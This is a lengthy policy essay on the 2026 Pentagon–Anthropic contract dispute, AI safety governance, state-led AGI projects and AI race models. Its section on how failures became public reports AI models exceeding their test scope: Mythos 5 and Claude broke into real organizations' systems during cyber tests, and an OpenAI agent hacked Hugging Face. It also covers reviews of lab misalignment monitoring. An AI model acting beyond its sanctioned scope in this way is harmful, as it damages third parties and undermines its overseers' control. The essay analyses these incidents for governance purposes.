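The eight companies are not equivalent replacements for Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were there mainly to provide cloud computing, and Nvidia and the start-up Reflection work on open-weight models. The only suppliers of models near the frontier were OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI and its Grok models.

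Michael wanted these companies to compete. On the All-In podcast in March, he said he needed redundancy and wanted to give them all "the same exact terms". If he succeeded, no supplier could cite a rival's better contract when negotiating its own.

### The clause about refusals

Even if a military contract allows every lawful use, the model may still decline some requests because of how it was trained. The Pentagon tried to address this with OpenAI.

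In September, the news site The Intercept published contract records it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's $200 million agreement that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same number.

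OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesman said that the released document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also said the document was a draft.

The Intercept had asked only for signed, final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the final one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to check.

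The change of answer looks bad, but a clerk could have released the wrong file, and OpenAI would be taking a risk by flatly denying a clause that a court might later make public. It is unclear from the public record whether the clause survived. In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for it. If OpenAI is telling the truth, a supplier got a term removed that the Pentagon wanted, in the same month that Anthropic was refusing another.

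### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. The law mainly lets the government make companies accept its orders and fill them first. The Pentagon does this by attaching a priority rating to roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for parts and materials. The law also allows loans, subsidies and demands for information. In 2023 the Biden administration cited it to make AI companies report on their largest training runs.

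The Defense Production Act does not let a president take over a company. Its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

Commerce Department rules limit what the government can demand with a priority order. As long as a supplier treats its customers alike, it may reject the order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or if the order is for an item it does not supply. No court has applied these rules to an AI model, so the right-hand column below is a rough legal judgment.

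| What the government might demand from a lab | How strong its case would be |
|---|---|
| The existing military model, ahead of other customers, on the usual terms | Strong, since this is what the law is for |
| The same model without the contract's limits on use | Uncertain, because the limits may count as regular terms of sale |
| A version retrained to refuse less | Weaker, because the lab does not sell that product |
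| A copy of the weights to run and retrain | Untested, since the law covers allocating "materials, services, and facilities" but courts have not said whether weights qualify |
| A better model next year | Weak in practice, because an order cannot make researchers succeed |

The second row mattered for Anthropic. The two limits were only in the contract, so the Pentagon could have argued that it wanted the same model and disputed only the contract terms. Anthropic could have replied that its usage policy was a regular term of sale, but that argument would have been awkward because the company had already given the military different terms from everyone else.

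The closest precedent for retraining is a 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple. A judge ordered Apple, under a different law, to write software that would help investigators unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the order would compel it to speak through its code. The FBI dropped the case after buying an unlocking tool from someone else, so no appeals court decided whether the government can force a company to weaken its safeguards.

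Using the act would also have been hard to reconcile with the supply chain designation. As Lin noted, it would have meant that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation meant that Claude was a threat to it. If the government had compelled Anthropic to supply Claude, it would have had trouble explaining the ban, and the ban gave Anthropic a strong argument against compulsion.

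### What each side stood to lose

Removing Claude took longer than the 180 days Hegseth had allowed. On September 10, 195 days after his announcement, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Lin's March injunction cannot explain the delay, because it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

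The military also used Claude throughout its war with Iran, where AI helped staff identify targets, so it was relying on a company it had officially called a danger. Michael said the Maven targeting system had switched away from Claude "months ago", but according to some later reports, Claude was still running in it in late September. If those reports are right, the most important system was among the slowest to change.

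The delay came partly from getting software onto classified networks and partly from Anthropic's own efforts. On the All-In podcast, Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers. Insiders told Axios in March that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok might need months to come close to Claude in warfare. By September Michael was saying that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT. Both claims came from people with a stake in the dispute, but they could both be true, since AI models can change a lot in six months.

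Michael called relying on one model a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. In May he had promised that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

Anthropic had little to lose from the contract itself, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue it reported that February. An agreement of the same size was worth about 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue, so neither lab needed the money enough to change its rules.

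The blacklist was much more dangerous to Anthropic. The company told the court that it could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because contractors and other companies would avoid a supplier that the government had branded a security risk. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly value of the contract. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. These are Anthropic's own estimates, made to persuade a judge. Its revenue grew rapidly in the following months, though by then Lin had blocked most of the government's measures. The Pentagon bought too little from Anthropic for its own spending to matter, so its strongest leverage was over the company's other customers.

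### When a military buyer gets its way

In most markets, a buyer's power depends on how many suppliers offer something nearly as good and how hard it is to switch. A buyer who can switch to an equal product in a week loses almost nothing when a supplier refuses the buyer's terms, but if switching takes seven months, the supplier can hold out for at least that long.

In February, Anthropic was the Pentagon's only approved supplier on its classified networks, and switching would be slow and expensive. The rule predicts that threatening to leave would not make Anthropic yield, and Anthropic did not yield. But other labs had comparable models that lacked only approval and integration, so the Pentagon could get what it wanted from them by waiting. By May it had several suppliers, all on broad terms.

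The Pentagon never got Claude without the two limits, but Anthropic could not keep those limits on military AI as a whole, because the work went to companies with looser ones. When several suppliers are nearly equal, a military can get capable AI on roughly the terms it wants, but this does not let it dictate terms to any particular lab.

The May agreements are weaker support for the rule than they seem, because they don't show why the companies accepted the terms. The companies may have signed because a rival would otherwise take the contract, or because they had just watched the government try to ruin Anthropic's business and feared the same treatment.

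Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, is a clearer test. Officials thought its ability to find software flaws would be hard to buy elsewhere. News reports cited in the California order said that the NSA was deploying it that month, so one part of the Pentagon was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest was removing Anthropic's older ones. The government made an exception when it had no good substitute, as it did when it kept SpaceX's contracts in 2025.

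An older case supports the same conclusion. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Maven after thousands of its employees protested. Google's refusal did the Pentagon little harm because many companies supplied image recognition, and the program later grew.

The rule leaves out the government's power to punish suppliers. An ordinary customer can only stop buying, but the Pentagon could also frighten a supplier's other customers, and the D.C. Circuit let it keep part of that power. Using it also hurts the Pentagon. Anthropic is one of the three companies with the strongest models on the market in December 2026, so excluding it left fewer suppliers competing for the Pentagon's work, and a second exclusion would do more harm. Some firms may also decide that military work is not worth the risk. A source in the contracting industry told Washington Technology's sister publication that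 companies feared losing work over their past decisions or public stances.

### One quarrel, one administration

This dispute is weak evidence about military buyers in general, because personal hostility made it worse. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". Almost everyone else involved told Axios that the rupture would not have happened without Hegseth and Amodei. Another administration might have accepted the two limits or ended the contract without a blacklist.

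Even within this administration, officials disagreed about Anthropic. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official was defending the blacklist after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken about the company. If the president's advisers cannot agree on whether Anthropic is a threat or a partner, its treatment is weak evidence of what the next government would do.

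The Pentagon's bargaining position could also change with the market. In early 2026 several labs had similar models, so the Pentagon could turn to another if one refused its terms. If one lab pulled a year ahead, officials would face a much harder choice and be more tempted to compel it to cooperate. The military would hardly need to negotiate if open-weight models caught up.

Outsiders also mostly see the negotiations that fail. A lawsuit by Anthropic made its emails public, and a lawsuit by a news site revealed the argument over OpenAI's refusal rates. Other labs may have won quiet concessions from the Pentagon, or given up limits they never mentioned in public.

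## Safety standards under company and state control

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what the military could do with a finished model. Safety rules start earlier, with the decision whether to train a model, and also cover testing, release and accident reporting. In 2026 frontier labs mostly write these rules themselves, and outsiders check part of the work. A military program would write its own rules and classify the results. Its closest precedent is the American nuclear weapons program, which designed very good locks for its weapons but hid serious accidents for decades.

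| | Company model, ordinary customers | Company model, military customer | Nuclear weapons program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The company, under disclosure laws | The Pentagon and the company, by contract | The agencies that build and hold the weapons |
| Who tests | The company, government institutes, outside groups | The Pentagon and the company | Government laboratories |
| Who can stop deployment | The company, and informally the White House | The Pentagon | The president and the agencies |
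| Who learns of failures | Regulators, and the public if the company publishes | Cleared officials, sometimes the company | Cleared officials, and the public often decades later |

### Rules that companies write

A lab's safety framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the lab will add as its models approach them. Companies can rewrite these frameworks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that many thresholds were vague and that Anthropic's framework let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival pulled ahead. In February 2026, *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train stronger models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. By August, the company had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for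 new biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

Dangerous test results interrupted OpenAI's work that summer, and the company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after it crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. On August 18 OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, because an agent it was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, X-Risk Daily reported. By October outside researchers were publishing tests of the finished Astra.

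Laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers statutes in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's statute requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

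The White House has relied on voluntary pledges. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord in September and later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates, so a major customer helps oversee its suppliers' safety. The White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating frontier models, so the public cannot check what federal testers look for (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*).

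### What METR could and could not check

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has examined Anthropic's safety claims more closely than any other outside group. Anthropic argued in its August report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). It reasoned that the models were probably not very good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It expected monitoring and other safeguards to limit much of the remaining danger.

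Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk had probably been low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, not that the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that later models pose a low risk, since each new release is usually more capable.

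METR's access to Anthropic has improved, but the company still controls much of the evidence. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. That month, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and dropped its veto over their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

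In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers, so readers could not judge for themselves.

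Testing has technical limits too. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR also cannot block a release.

### How the public learned of failures

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a serious failure of its own. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, deliberately leaving internet access on, and the cyber safeguards used on the public model were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published an account in August and no longer routinely allows internet access in such tests. Anthropic published an analysis of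 the model's behavior in October.

Anthropic had found similar cases in tests built by an outside partner. The tests told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and Claude broke into other organizations' systems. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported in September that the company had found a fourth while assembling transcripts for outside review by METR. That incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it about seven months later because its first search had missed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

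### Where the law exempts armies

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells one system to both armies and hospitals must still comply, but a system it builds only for a defense ministry is exempt. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defense. White House rules on how federal agencies use AI exclude national security systems, and California's AI law does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk.

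The EU's justification is that international law is a better framework for military AI. But the laws of war mainly govern the use of force and contain little about how a lab should test a model before handing it over.

Company rules also weaken in military use. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept to the company's two limits, though OpenAI says it can oversee how the military uses its models. If a lab trains a special version of a model on classified data, outside tests of the public version may not apply to it, and few outside testers could examine it.

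### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that defend ships and bases under human supervision are exempt from these reviews.

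Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the January 2026 AI strategy did not explicitly withdraw this directive, but warned that the strategy's "any lawful use" clause could leave commanders unsure how much human control they must keep. OpenAI's contract wording still cited the 2023 version of the directive weeks after the strategy was issued. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress and only has to notify Congress within 30 days.

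The Pentagon's new AI strategy redefined "responsible AI". In 2020 the Pentagon had adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant that people could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. The new strategy did not mention those principles. In a section promising "Hard-Nosed Realism", it instead called for models that give "objectively truthful responses" without "ideological ‘tuning’", and without supplier policies that limit lawful military uses. It also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

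In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The military can still test AI elsewhere, but it lost independent reviewers just before it began rapidly adopting frontier models.

### Locks and secrets in the nuclear program

State control can produce very careful engineering. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe saw a lone American soldier guarding German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code from American commanders. Later versions of the locks disabled themselves after too many wrong codes.

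Engineers at Sandia, the government laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, designed bombs to fail safely. They put the firing circuit behind "strong links", switches that close only on a signal that no accident would plausibly produce. They added "weak links", parts that fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong links can melt. From 1968, the standard required that the chance of a weapon producing a nuclear explosion in an accident be less than one in a million. In more than 80 years, no nuclear weapon has done so.

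Luck contributed to that record. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In 1969 a Sandia engineer, Parker Jones, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Officials had long denied any danger, and Jones's memo became public only in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it. The Pentagon has publicly listed 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980. Schlosser reported a Sandia study that counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in "significant" incidents by early 1968, though that count included much milder cases.

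The people who found dangers in nuclear weapons could not always stop their deployment. In 1974 Sandia warned the Pentagon that older bombs on alert aircraft did not meet the safety standard. The Air Force kept some on alert into the late 1980s because upgrades competed with new weapons for money.

Secrecy did more harm at the factories. In December 1949 operators at the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to help the Air Force learn to detect Soviet plants. By comparison, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released about 15 to 20 curies. Hanford's operators did not warn the people living downwind, who learned of the release in 1986, when the government declassified thousands of pages of records. In 1989 the FBI raided the Energy Department's bomb factory at Rocky Flats, near Denver, and the contractor, Rockwell, later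 pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

For most of this period, the agency that made the nuclear weapons also judged whether its plants were safe. Congress created an independent board to oversee them in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. The government estimates that the cleanup will cost more than $500 billion, over fifteen times the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

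Outsiders could eventually detect some of this contamination with instruments, but a secret AI model's misbehavior might leave no trace outside its logs, so a military could hide it more easily than a leaking tank. Government bodies do sometimes disclose failures. AISI published its failed test because it is a civilian institute with a public mission. This suggests that secrecy is a bigger obstacle to accountability than state ownership.

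### A design for a safer state project

Hastings-Woodhouse tried to design a government project that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all mental tasks, without repeating these mistakes. The plan has seven features, and it is easiest to see how they work together by following one training run.

Before the training run starts, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. A civilian-led board of technical experts would have to approve the step by a supermajority. Congress would give the board binding authority, which the nuclear safety board lacks. The team would return to the board after initial training, before letting project staff use the model, and before giving the model access to new systems.

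During the training run, the team would report at regular intervals, whenever computing power passed a set level, and whenever the model showed a listed dangerous ability. Any staff member could halt training immediately through a designated colleague, who would be kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. The president could order a halt through the same colleague, because the data center would have no outside connection for a remote shutdown. Worried staff could bring a case anonymously to a panel through a protected dissent channel.

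Auditors would look for flaws in the project's safety methods, while a separate team estimated the probability of catastrophe at each step. An intelligence office would track China's progress and plan for crises, such as the theft of the model. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping that office separate from the builders, who might otherwise exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster.

A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether other countries were complying with an AI treaty, possibly through controls inside chips. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its own research, because a thirtyfold acceleration might require thirty times as many hours of human review.

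Hastings-Woodhouse does not recommend creating the project and warns that a careless or insecure one could damage national security more than the status quo does. The plan also depends on scientific methods that do not yet exist. Nobody can write a convincing safety case for models much stronger than today's, so a project that followed these rules would have to pause. A government that started the project to win a race would be under strong pressure to relax the rules.

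### Testing the case for each path

Advocates of state control argue that governments can protect models better than companies can. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that no lab had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the one that would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Labs have tightened security since, but stopping a determined foreign intelligence service probably requires government help.

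The US government has lost secrets too. Soviet spies took the design of the atomic bomb from Los Alamos. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and in May 2017 attackers used one of them in the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. State control would probably make theft harder, but it would also give rival intelligence services a single target.

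A state could also slow down more easily, in theory, because a single project would have no domestic competitor to fear. But the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, did not slow down when Allied intelligence found late in 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and did not resume it for more than thirty years, but by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Moscow had already stopped testing. States have slowed down when their rivals did, so the ability to halt one national project may matter less than it seems.

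The best argument for company control is that outsiders can scrutinize and sue companies. Scrutiny has worked faster than it did in the nuclear program, and public accounts of the 2026 hacking incidents appeared within months. But companies also keep secrets, and Anthropic withheld key evidence to protect itself from rivals rather than from spies.

Liability weakens when a government is the customer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over design flaws if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. A lab might be able to use that defense if it trained a model to refuse less in order to meet a Pentagon specification. Suing the government itself is harder. In 1984 a federal judge awarded damages to people who developed cancer after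 nuclear tests in Nevada, but an appeals court reversed the award because the law bars lawsuits over officials' policy choices. Congress began compensating victims in 1990.

Safeguards are weak in the arrangement the US military uses now, where a company's model runs on a classified network. The company may relax its own rules for the military, few outside testers can inspect the model, some laws don't apply, and the government contractor defense may block lawsuits. A state-led project with a strong board could be safer, and giving a civilian regulator authority over military versions could also improve safety. A state-led project without a strong board would probably be worse than the current arrangement.

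### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
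|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| How the government could stop a model | By blocking dangerous models | By refusing approval before release | By blocking internal or public use |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Full licensing system | Liability for models' unintended harm to others, and possible limits on the pace of development |

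CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would give a legal role to groups like METR, which now depend on companies' invitations. MONITOR would turn the administration's current informal practice of approving releases into law.

The SAFE AI Act would change the most. It covers models used only inside a company, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months, while labs now release major models every few months.

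SAFE would also move the United States closer to a state-led project by giving the government much of the control over development, though not the finished model. Its evaluators would learn how the labs work, which the government would need to know if it ever took one over. But they would work for a civilian department, and the Pentagon could still run the approved model on classified networks, where most outsiders could not see how it was used.

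## Theory and argument about races

Safety rules slow a project down, so a government or company that fears a rival will want to skip some of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this temptation, which helps in judging whether one state project would be more careful than several private labs. Later writers have asked what happens when rivals can watch each other, attack each other or bring in allies, and they disagree sharply about what Washington should do.

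### How a race erodes safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and a maximum, μ, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

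A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are four labs, μ is 1 and e is 0.5, and no lab knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If all four choose a safety level of 0.5, each wins a quarter of the time. If one lab then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth 0.5 to it on average and a rival's win is worth 0.25, so it gains 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, but only if this lab wins, which happens a quarter of the time, so it loses 0.0025 as well. The gain and the loss cancel, so no lab wants to change its choice, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

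In general, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the teams' hostility and n is the number of teams. With eight labs, each wins less often, so it suffers less from its own carelessness but gains just as much from cutting corners. Safety falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%. Doubling the hostility among four labs has the same effect, because the formula multiplies hostility by the number of teams.

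Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about each other. The table applies their three formulas to invented inputs, so the percentages are not estimates of real risk.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Maximum skill (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
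| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in every row, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes chances to stay ahead. In the last row, skill counts for more, so teams gain less by skipping precautions and skip fewer of them.

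When all competitors know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of hostility between them. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4 and still win. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, and a win that risky is worth less to it than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.4, the leader could double its safety to 0.8. This is the reasoning behind the claim that a country with a clear lead can be careful without losing the race.

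### One project or several

Suppose three of the four labs are American and one is Chinese, and Washington merges the American ones, leaving two teams. If hostility stays at 0.5, the risk in the first column falls from 50% to zero. If the merger turns a commercial rivalry into a contest between states and hostility doubles, the risk goes back to 50%. The merger therefore lowers this risk only if hostility less than doubles.

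The model treats every pair of teams as equally hostile, so it probably overstates the benefit of merging the American labs. If those labs mind losing to each other much less than they mind losing to China, a merger removes only the milder rivalries and leaves the one with China.

A merged project might also gain a bigger lead by pooling its chips, which would allow more caution. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists reasons the lead might not grow. China could merge its own labs in response, try harder to steal the model or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and fewer teams would try fewer ideas. A government that had presented the project to voters as a race would also find it hard to pause, even with a lead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that the leaders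 of any such project keep the option of abandoning the race if they find they cannot build the system safely.

Leaving the labs private keeps more companies in the race, which can weaken safety but also improve it. Companies look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible, and regulators can limit the worst shortcuts. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the labs is probably worse overall, mainly because it would put too much power in a few hands. Private labs also look less like an arms program to Beijing, though that difference has shrunk since reports that the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese networks.

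Much of the danger in the model comes from two assumptions. The first, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, is that a disaster hurts every team equally. If a failed project ruined only its owner, a rival's failure would not hurt the other teams, so they would have less to gain from winning and would take more care. The second is that the first team to finish gets the whole prize. In 2026 several labs sell comparable models within months of each other, which makes coming second bearable. Someone who expects AI to improve suddenly and put one developer far ahead should therefore worry more about racing than someone who expects the labs to stay close.

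The model is useful for identifying which factors matter and the direction of their effects. It cannot give the probability of a disaster or a state project, because nobody knows how to measure the hostility between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When rivals can see each other stop

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and never react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses, but a firm that stops can keep selling what it has already built. Early on, the extra profit from advancing outweighs the risk, so each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Later, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described roughly that preference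 in January 2026.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. The first to stop knows that its rival will see this and, no longer facing competition, will prefer to stop too. A monopolist would stop at that point or earlier, which is an argument for a single project as long as no foreign rival exists.

The result depends on good information and on trust. If news of a halt reaches the firms slowly enough, they can get stuck in a pattern where neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks the other is probably the reckless kind that never stops, both race until the disaster comes. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can backfire, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

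Fudenberg and Koh note that the players could also be countries. In that case, secrecy is a serious drawback of military control. OpenAI announced its slowdown in August 2026, and outsiders could watch what it released. China would find it much harder to confirm that a classified American program had stopped. This does not contradict the older model, in which knowledge raises the risk because learning that a rival is close behind encourages a team to rush. Here the team learns that its rival has stopped, which lets it stop too.

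### A commission calls for a race

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the top of its recommendations. All twelve members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, its highest priority.

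Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reported that the proposal included no specific investment strategies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Apollo and Manhattan projects had, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The program would count as state-led only if those contracts gave the government control of training as well as the model, and would otherwise be a very large subsidy.

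Kuiken argued that the United States had to get the technology first. Asked about losing control of it, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. His better argument was that the United States should not rely on intelligence agencies to announce one day that China was ahead. The CIA misjudged when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb, which supports his point.

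The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication by a freelance journalist, replied that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Leicht raises a more basic objection in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. Unlike the bomb, AI already attracts private investors, who might leave if the government took over and returns became uncertain. On that view, the United States was already winning the race, and the project might do worse than the private effort it replaced. The objection is weaker if private investment dries up or if the military needs something that customers will not pay for.

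### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the two main assumptions behind the race and argues that they make racing self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

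If both are true, China would have strong reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Washington could avoid an attack if Beijing did not grasp the stakes, but then there would be nobody to race. It could also avoid one by keeping the project secret, but a project that size would be very hard to hide. The only other way would be for Beijing to think it would win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Better security against spies would stop rivals from keeping pace by stealing the work, but it would make them more likely to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

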